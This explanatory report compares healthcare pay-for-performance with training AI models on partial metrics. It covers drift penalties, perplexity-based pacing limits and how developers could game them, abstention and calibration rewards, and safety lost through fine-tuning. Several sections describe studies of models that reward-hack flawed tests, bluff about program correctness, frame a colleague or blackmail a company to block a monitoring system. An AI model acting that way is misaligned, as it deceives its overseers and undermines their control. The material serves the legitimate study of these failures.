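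The theorem describes what happens when optimisation runs to its end, but a developer can stop at the second row of the table. It also assumes that more of one attribute always uses up resources, which excludes the strongest kind of joint production. In the multitask model with γ at −0.5, a first unit of unpaid work reduces the total burden on a doctor who is already doing two units of paid work, whereas C can't fall when an attribute increases. The theorem therefore shows how much harm competition between attributes can do, without establishing that the attributes of an AI model's answers compete.

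Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the proxy can prevent the harm. At each stage, the designer rewards whichever attributes currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Utility rises as long as the system wastes nothing and changes slowly enough for the designer to keep up. In the example, the designer should reward accuracy until the two attributes are equal, and then stop.

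### No wage and no working day

A doctor can decide that a payment isn't worth the work it requires, but a model makes no such decision because the training algorithm changes its parameters (its adjustable numbers) directly. A model in everyday use usually receives no reward. It also doesn't have to divide a limited working day between tasks, since copies of the same model can answer thousands of people at once.

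Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the objection that an AI system seems to need no incentive to behave well, because its designer gives it its goal. They reply that the stated reward may differ from what people value, and that a system optimising the stated reward can then work against them. This shows that a model can end up behaving in ways its designer did not want, but not that it bargains as an employee would. The premise that rewards change behaviour still holds, and is if anything safer for models than for doctors. Californian medical groups could largely disregard a small bonus, whereas a training algorithm changes a model without needing its cooperation.

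Some economists think that AI agents respond to money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to model an agent as maximising its payment minus the cost of the work. However, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) found that paying agents for success they had only claimed made almost no difference to verified success, which was 54.4% with a fixed prompt and 54.7% with the payment. Both papers concern payments for doing tasks, not the rewards that change a model during training.

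Wang and Huang avoid the question of motives by assuming only that a model behaves as if it were dividing a fixed budget of effort among different qualities. It gives each quality this weight:

- measured quality: λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true value
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true value

Here λ is how much the score, rather than what the designer values, drives behaviour. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to divide between two equally valuable qualities, and each quality equals the square root of the tokens it gets. If λ is 0.5 and both the reward and the true value are 1, the measured quality has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0.5. The model gives 800 tokens to the measured quality and 200 to the other. Total quality is 42.4, compared with 44.7 under the best split of 500 each.

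Wang and Huang prove that a model with a fixed budget never spends more than the ideal amount on unmeasured qualities, and normally spends less. But a model can fall short of the ideal and still improve. If the model in the example had spent only 150 tokens on the unmeasured quality before training, 200 would be an improvement. Under the QOF, most unrewarded care likewise improved, even where it fell below its projected trend. Their analysis also takes λ as given, though training on the score helps determine it.

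The end of a reward also affects models and doctors differently. When the QOF stopped paying for certain care, recorded levels of that care fell within a year. If a developer stops rewarding clear explanations, the model's parameters don't change, so it explains things just as clearly until someone trains it further. That later training may weaken the behaviour by changing the parameters it depends on.

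### What could take the place of effort

A model doesn't have a clinician's limited working day, but its behaviours may still compete, most obviously for space in an answer. If a model must reply in 200 words, a reward for covering more facts may leave less room for warnings. But many answers have no strict limit, and Wang and Huang themselves describe models that write more because longer answers score better. A model that can write more can add facts without cutting warnings.

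*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also treats the number of tokens as effort. But the agent in that paper chooses which language model to run and pays for the tokens, so it is more like a company selling a service than a model in training.

A second possible limit is capacity, since a model stores what it learns in a finite number of parameters. A small model that must learn many unrelated skills could run out of capacity. It is less clear that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would have to give up one style of answer to learn another.

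Competition can also arise without any shortage, because one adjustment to the parameters affects many behaviours. For a small training step that follows the slope of the measured score,

change in unmeasured behaviour ≈ step size × sum of (measured slope × unmeasured slope)

The sum runs over all the parameters, and each slope is the improvement from slightly increasing one of them. Suppose a model has two parameters, with measured slopes of 3 and 1. If the unmeasured slopes are 1 and −2, the sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, and the unmeasured behaviour improves. If they are −1 and 1, the sum is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, and it gets worse. The sign of this sum plays the role of −γ in the multitask model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) similarly compares the links among a worker's tasks to the ways features of an AI system's output constrain each other.

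Shared internal representations, patterns of activity that a model uses for several tasks, are the closest equivalent to joint production. A model that learns to track what each part of a program does could use this both to pass tests and to explain the code. Unlike a nurse's recall system, a shared representation can also easily spread harmful behaviour. If training strengthens a general tendency to do whatever satisfies a checker, that tendency could appear in tasks with no checker. The third premise is almost certainly true of AI models, since most behaviours depend on many of the same parameters, but it can't be used to predict whether a given behaviour will improve or worsen.

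### A penalty for changing too much

Developers often limit these side effects by penalising a model for drifting away from its original behaviour. The training algorithm then maximises

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

The second average is over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the new model comes to favour answers that the original rarely gave. A higher β means a stronger penalty. The best possible response to this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

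original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose a model writes programs and earns a reward of 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. At first, 50% of its programs work and 60% are easy to read, though no one measures readability. The table compares two versions of the model. In one, readable programs are less likely to work than unreadable ones (40% of working programs are readable, against 80% of those that fail). In the other, the link is reversed.

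| Penalty | Programs that work | Readable, if readable code works less often | Readable, if readable code works more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Strong (β = 4) | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| Medium (β = 1) | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| Weak (β = 0.25) | 98% | 41% | 79% |

The same reward makes code less readable in one model and more readable in the other, though neither model has a limited amount of effort to divide among tasks. The direction depends on how readability correlates with reward in each model's original answers, and the penalty limits the size of the change. A strong penalty also prevents most of the improvement the developer wanted.

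In both versions, the share of working programs that are readable never changes, because the ideal response makes high-scoring answers more common without favouring one working program over another. This sets a minimum level of readability, whereas there is no such minimum for the unpaid work that a family practice neglects. Real training only approximates the ideal response, however, and may also change the share of working programs that are readable.

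*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward as a contract and includes a related mathematical term, entropy regularisation, in the model's response. It notes that this leads to different solutions from those in earlier economic work on the same kind of problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more complete safeguard, in which the system may not change any attribute that the proxy ignores, so every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the designer would have to know what those attributes are and how to keep them fixed, while a drift penalty requires only the original model.

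### Developers resemble hospitals

The comparison works better for AI developers than for the models they train. A developer has limited staff, money and computing power, and must decide which abilities to train and which to test. If customers or regulators judge its models by a few scores, it can shift staff and computing power towards improving those scores, much as hospitals in north-west England seem to have shifted resources towards the conditions covered by Advancing Quality.

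Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to a developer that responds to a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The developer divides its effort among several kinds of training, and one kind can improve many questions at once, so the model allows for joint production. For a single question, the best weight in the overall score is

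value × improvability ÷ (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

A valuable question should therefore count for less if developers can hardly improve on it or if its results vary a lot by chance. Using small public models, the team estimated that training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve results on half of the questions, reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) on a third, and pretraining, the first stage, on only 14%. They conclude that counting every question equally would steer developers towards training on example answers, but they did not observe what developers do. They also cite healthcare pay-for-performance as a case where a single score predictably draws effort away from what people value. The evidence on unrewarded care does not support such a strong claim.

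A current dispute about slowing AI development illustrates how developers might respond to a metric. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so stronger models generally have lower values:

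perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (the quantity behind perplexity), about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

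Kaplan also argued that the limit would be easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, developers could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that do occur. Even a few bad predictions have a large effect. A model that gives a probability of ½ to each of four tokens has a perplexity of 2, but if it gives one of them 1/1,000 instead, its perplexity rises to 9.5. Perplexity, like QOF records, can therefore change when the thing it is meant to track has not.

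Kaplan also worried that developers would put more work into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover and which may be more likely to teach models unwanted behaviour. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In the multitask model, whether Kaplan's prediction holds depends on γ. If pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for staff and computers (γ = 0.5, with v at 1), a developer facing no limit puts 0.67 units of effort into each, and a limit that cuts pretraining to 0.33 raises reinforcement learning to 0.83. But better pretraining may also make reinforcement learning more productive. If this makes γ negative, say −0.5, the developer starts with 2 units of each, and halving pretraining lowers reinforcement learning to 1.5. Larsen and colleagues are unsure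 how far continued progress in later training depends on better pretraining, though they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough. The prediction is therefore reasonable but not certain, and because the limits are only a proposal, nobody has been able to observe how developers would respond.

Developers could also shift effort into research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Anthropic's point that developers might spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this concern, because a developer that later abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They still support perplexity limits because they think auditors would probably notice blatant gaming and the developers could then amend the rules. Kaplan would rather add more measures, including the finished model's abilities, its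 capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The designers of the QOF similarly kept their list of indicators long.

Unlike hospitals, AI developers often choose or build the tests on which others judge them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this lets them favour tests on which their own systems do well. Developers can also drop a measure without affecting any existing model, but if they train the next model without it, that model could lose the behaviour the measure rewarded.

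### Which mechanisms carry over

| Mechanism in healthcare | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The metric leaves some valued work unrewarded | Carries over | Designers can't foresee or score everything they want |
| An organisation moves resources to rewarded work | Carries over, for developers | They divide limited staff and computing power among kinds of training and testing |
| Scores change without a matching change in the work | Carries over | Models can learn to please a judge, and developers can alter perplexity without altering ability |
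| Rewarded work uses up a person's time and energy | Carries over in part | Answer length, capacity and conflicting updates can create competition, but a model has no working day |
| Joint production | Carries over in part | Shared representations link behaviours, but can spread harm as well as benefit |
| Concern for patients protects unpaid care | Carries over in part | A drift penalty preserves existing behaviour, whether or not it is valuable |
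| Care declines when its payment stops | Does not carry over to an existing model | Its parameters stay the same until further training |
| Motivation crowding-out | Does not carry over | Training changes parameters directly, and nobody has shown that models have a separate motive that rewards could weaken |

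## What happens to unmeasured behaviour when AI models are trained on partial metrics

An AI model with high benchmark scores can fall short in real work, just as a family practice with a high QOF score can fall short in the work the score leaves out. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

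Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which the leading models from the two companies both averaged 65%. They explain that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. A model can evidently top the index without being able to do the job. But these results can't establish that training for benchmarks caused the shortfall, because real work may be harder, since it also requires a model to gather context and use tools.

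Researchers measure a reward's effect by training a copy of a model and comparing it with the original, so they don't have to estimate from past trends what would have happened without the reward. They can also compare two copies trained on the same questions with different rewards. The main weakness of these experiments is that they mostly use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The strongest current models are far bigger, and the effects may be larger or smaller in them.

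### Questions that have no answer

A model that is rewarded only for right answers has nothing to gain from replying "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this affects four open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply always earned 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earned 0.05 on average.

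The team then asked questions that nobody could answer, such as a word problem with a key number missing or a question about where all the aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

The team then added the missing quality to the reward by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" received a reward of 1. In each table cell, the first figure is for training on solvable problems alone and the second is for training on the mixture.

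| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% |

The three larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems far more often, but their scores on school maths fell by two to five points. On a harder competition with only 40 problems, all four models lost between three and ten points. The smallest model rarely declined unanswerable problems until they made up 30% of its training data, when its refusal rate rose to about 90%. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on solvable maths fell from about 55% to 45%.

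The only factual questions Shi and colleagues tested were unanswerable, and all their answerable questions were maths. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on these, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% could reflect either good judgement or the same blanket response.

Training made the three-word reply rarer because it always earned less than a lucky guess, not because models lacked the time or space to write it. The initial loss therefore only looks like displacement. The tendency to answer regardless carried over to questions without answers. In the gradient formula, the slopes for answering and declining pointed in opposite directions.

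Two later papers differ on how easily a reward can restore the behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model declined 41% of the questions. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question. On open-ended questions the reward did not reduce wrong answers, because the models rarely said "I don't know" and training had little to reinforce. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a better balance when models are also rewarded for correctly stating what a question lacks, with declining, explaining and answering correctly all improving during training.

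### Confidence in an answer

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. One copy earned a reward only for correct answers. A second copy also had to state its confidence, and its reward depended on how well that confidence matched the result.

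The table shows the share of correct answers and the calibration error, for which zero is perfect. To calculate the error, the team sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averaged the gaps. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions that neither copy was trained on.

| Reward | Trained task, correct | Trained task, error | Other tasks, correct | Other tasks, error |
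|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures suggest that the correctness reward made the model more confident on every task, although calibration improved on the trained task and worsened on the others. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain has an error of 0.37, which matches the table. Constant certainty would also produce the 0.46 error on the other tasks. The original model's errors imply an average stated confidence of about 93%. Calibration on the trained task therefore improved only because more of the answers were right, a little like the practice whose blood pressure score rose because it recorded more readings.

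The second copy's reward was

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. If it states 70%, the average rises to 0.49. Stating any other confidence would earn less.

This formula also rewards accuracy. When confidence matches the true chance p, the average reward is

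p − p(1 − p) = p²

so an answer with a better chance of being right always earns more. Damani and colleagues show that not every calibration score has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the average reward for a well-calibrated answer is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). That is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. A model could then do better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence than by trying.

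Adding calibration to the reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one point. It also halved the error on tasks the model had not been trained on, a good spillover from one reward to other subjects. Part of the gain came from adding a discussion of uncertainty before the stated confidence, but most came from the reward. Without the discussion, the second copy's error on the trained task was still only 0.09, whereas adding the discussion to the first copy reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

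Later work has refined the remedy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) find that the parameter changes that raise a model's accuracy conflict with those that reduce its calibration error. This need not contradict the result of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the answers that receive the highest reward, not the training steps that lead to them. When Ma and colleagues separated the two objectives during training, they kept the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and greatly reduced overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also describes rewards that deliberately favour too much or too little confidence, for developers who need to trade accuracy against calibration.

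### The price of an honest answer

A missing quality is harder to add to the reward when a checker can verify only some of the honest answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that has to judge whether a program works. If the model calls the program faulty, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can try. If the model calls the program correct, tests can't prove that verdict. The reward is therefore b for every verdict of "correct", true or false, and r for an input that exposes a fault.

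On a faulty program, the model earns b for certain by bluffing. An honest attempt earns r only if the input works. If that happens with probability p, honesty pays better on average when

p × r > b

One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the reward for honesty had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing. The team varied the ratio pr/b in seven conditions, which included two code models, a logic task with the same structure, and maths questions where "I don't know" was the safe reply. Honesty never collapsed in runs with a ratio above 1, but in most conditions it collapsed when the ratio was low enough. Some runs just above 1 moved towards bluffing before they recovered, and those on the programming task did so almost completely. A developer who stopped training early could have concluded that the reward had failed.

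Rewarding honesty too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 2, both code models still recognised correct programs about as often as before. At 3, one called only 45% of them correct and the other 52%, because the reward for finding faults had also led the models to report faults in programs that had none. A developer therefore has to choose the right size of reward as well as the right target, much like the payer in Kaarbøe and Siciliani's model.

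Another comparison helps explain why the timing of a reward can matter. The researchers trained some copies with the real checker and others with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In the logic task at a ratio of 0.95, slightly too low for honesty to be the better-rewarded choice, all four copies trained with the checker lost much of their honesty but regained it, ending between 68% and 85%. Honesty collapsed in all four copies trained with the lottery. Only the checker rewarded the model for getting better at proving its answers, and this improvement raised p until honesty was again the better-rewarded choice.

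### Skills that improved or stayed the same

Rewarding one skill can also improve others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on maths problems alone. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions. The average maths score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives scores on eight tests outside maths.

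| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Healthcare exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
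| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

With reinforcement learning, all eight scores rose, though the ability to follow instructions barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, six of the eight fell.

Some of these changes probably don't reflect a change in skill. The planning score of 10.7% and the HaluEval score of 2.3% are so low that random guessing might well have done better, which suggests that the model often gave answers in a form the marking software couldn't read. In that case, part of the large gain in planning came from learning to format answers correctly. Medical records have the same problem, since better coding can look like better care. The 15-point gain in science is more convincing because the model started with a respectable score.

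Huan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both rewarded models for right answers to maths problems, drawn partly from the same collection. Huan's team found gains in science and programming, while Shi's team found that models stopped declining unanswerable questions. Working through a problem step by step is useful in science as well as maths, much as metformin lowered both blood sugar and triglycerides in Taiwan, but declining to answer earned nothing in either experiment. So the same reward can improve one unmeasured behaviour and damage another in closely related models.

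Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also affect how it answers solvable ones. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on questions with missing information slightly improved performance on hard but solvable maths, and made the model's reasoning shorter and less hesitant. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) states the converse finding in its title. A model that stops repeating itself may be better both at solving problems and at recognising those it can't solve.

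### Why reinforcement learning disturbs less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, then measured its earlier skills with six unrelated benchmarks. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings to compare the methods at equal levels of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the earlier skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them considerably. The reduction was greatest when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with sharp losses in the earlier skills.

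They attribute this to how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning takes answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more common, while training on example answers may use ones the model would almost never have given.

The team showed this with a small image classifier that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose that a model shown a 4 gives even digits a total probability of 70%, including 1% for 0. Reinforcement learning can raise the total to 100% while keeping the even digits in the same proportions, which is a change of ln(1 ÷ 0.7), or 0.36, on the measure that the drift penalty uses. If the examples instead teach the model to answer 0 for every even digit, it gets just as many right, but the change is ln(1 ÷ 0.01),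 or 4.6.

The distance from the original model accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot in the digit experiment, and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would teach the digit task while changing the model as little as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels preserved earlier skills even better than reinforcement learning did, so the distance matters more than the training method.

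Damani and colleagues came across the same problem by accident. In one version of their maths experiment, they used supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples to teach the model to discuss its uncertainty before reinforcement learning. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other tasks fell from 47.8% in the original model to 43.8%. When they skipped the fine-tuning step, accuracy on those tasks rose to 50.9%.

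However, a small distance does not protect every behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills such as general knowledge and programming, which the reward did not discourage. In Shi and colleagues' study, by contrast, the reward discouraged declining to answer whenever a model did so.

### Learning to exploit a flawed reward

A faulty reward can change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the trained task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced a result of this kind that Anthropic researchers had reported the year before. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that correct programs would fail. The model could still pass by exploiting weaknesses in the testing system, and its instructions included hints on how to do this. By the end of a short training run, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did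 so almost every time.

The researchers then put the models in simulated situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could expand its own role by inventing a legal violation and blaming a human colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. An automated auditor also held conversations with each model to test for deception and willingness to help with harmful plans. Jose and Stastny averaged ten such measures into a score, where higher means worse behaviour. The score rose as the models learned to exploit the tests, and the five models that did so ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that never learned to exploit them showed no such rise.

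In another set of runs, the instructions said that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed reward. These models also exploited the tests, but in the other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to exploit them.

This result fits neither displacement nor joint production. Both explain a side effect by what the rewarded work uses up or supplies, such as a nurse's time or a blood sample. The two groups of models exploited the same tests for the same reward, so if exploiting them had used up a capacity that honest behaviour needs, or taught a skill useful for framing a colleague, a sentence permitting it should have made little difference. A medical equivalent would be doctors who invented blood pressure readings for the QOF and went on to deceive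 their patients, but who would not have deceived them if the rules had called inventing readings an approved exercise.

The likely explanation is what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny suggest that human writing links cheating on a test with other bad conduct. Training that makes cheating more common may then make the other bad conduct more common too. When the instructions allow the exploit, using it no longer counts as cheating, so other bad conduct is less likely to follow.

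*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tested such instructions in supervised fine-tuning, offers a compatible explanation: the instruction already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, so training has less need to change the model's general behaviour. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that instructions that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour during training tend to leave less of it afterwards.

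Jose and Stastny also tried to change how the model treated the exploit before it learned to use it. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to exploit the tests, models trained on the documents behaved worse than those that were not, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test, but the result was similar when that test was excluded. How a model described an exploit was therefore a poor predictor of how practising it would change the model's behaviour.

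The documents did work when they were used to create a link rather than break one. Another set described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on that set, learning to exploit the tests made the model give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The same training on the tests had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

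All these results come from one model and one set of problems. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that another team, using different models, found no measurable benefit from permissive instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found such instructions more effective than training on documents, but its results varied so much between runs that an average could combine quite different outcomes.

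Permission may also hide the bad behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that models given common remedies can still misbehave when something in the context triggers it, and the first *Inoculation Prompting* paper likewise suggests that models may learn to misbehave only when such a trigger appears. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could miss this. In the experiment with documents and instructions, adding a set of instructions to every test prompt increased bad behaviour in all the models, though only very slightly in those trained with permission.

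### What later training does to earlier behaviour

When a behaviour is no longer rewarded, a model keeps it until further training changes it, but developers and their customers often train models further for other purposes.

Further training can weaken safety behaviour even when the new material is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train two models that refused dangerous requests, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though less so than after training on harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found larger effects in three models that process sound. Harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time before training on harmless audio and up to 87% of the time afterwards. The 87% figure is a worst case, because the researchers had selected harmless material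 that resembled harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning on later tasks may do less damage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without making models less safe, which agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found for other skills. But the safety studies used different models and tests, so the comparison between methods is indirect. Reinforcement learning can also still do damage, since Shi and colleagues' models no longer reliably declined unanswerable questions after it.

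Later training can apparently stop a model from acting on what it detects without removing its ability to detect it. In the audio models, training suppressed refusals but left the detection of harmful requests intact. Similarly, in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, a simple classifier could still identify the true verdict from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns detection into refusal, which would explain why safety behaviour is easy to lose but possible to recover.

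Teaching models good values before the later stages of training does not reliably protect against this either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that taught values through specially written documents. In some studies, the effects lasted through later reinforcement learning, but in another they mostly disappeared when the models learned to reason at length, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

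The closest equivalent to cutting a payment is a logic experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov. They first rewarded a model only for verdicts that it could prove, then began to reward unproved verdicts too, which removed much of the advantage of honesty. Three copies of the model stayed at least 67% honest after the change. Copies trained under the second reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and had recovered to no more than 47% after 160 steps.

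Honesty survived in this experiment partly because the first stage made the model better at writing valid proofs, not simply out of habit. Before that stage, 66% of its attempted proofs on the relevant problems were valid, and pr/b under the second reward would have been 0.92. The first stage raised the share of valid proofs to 77% and the ratio to about 1.07, so honesty still earned more reward than dishonesty.
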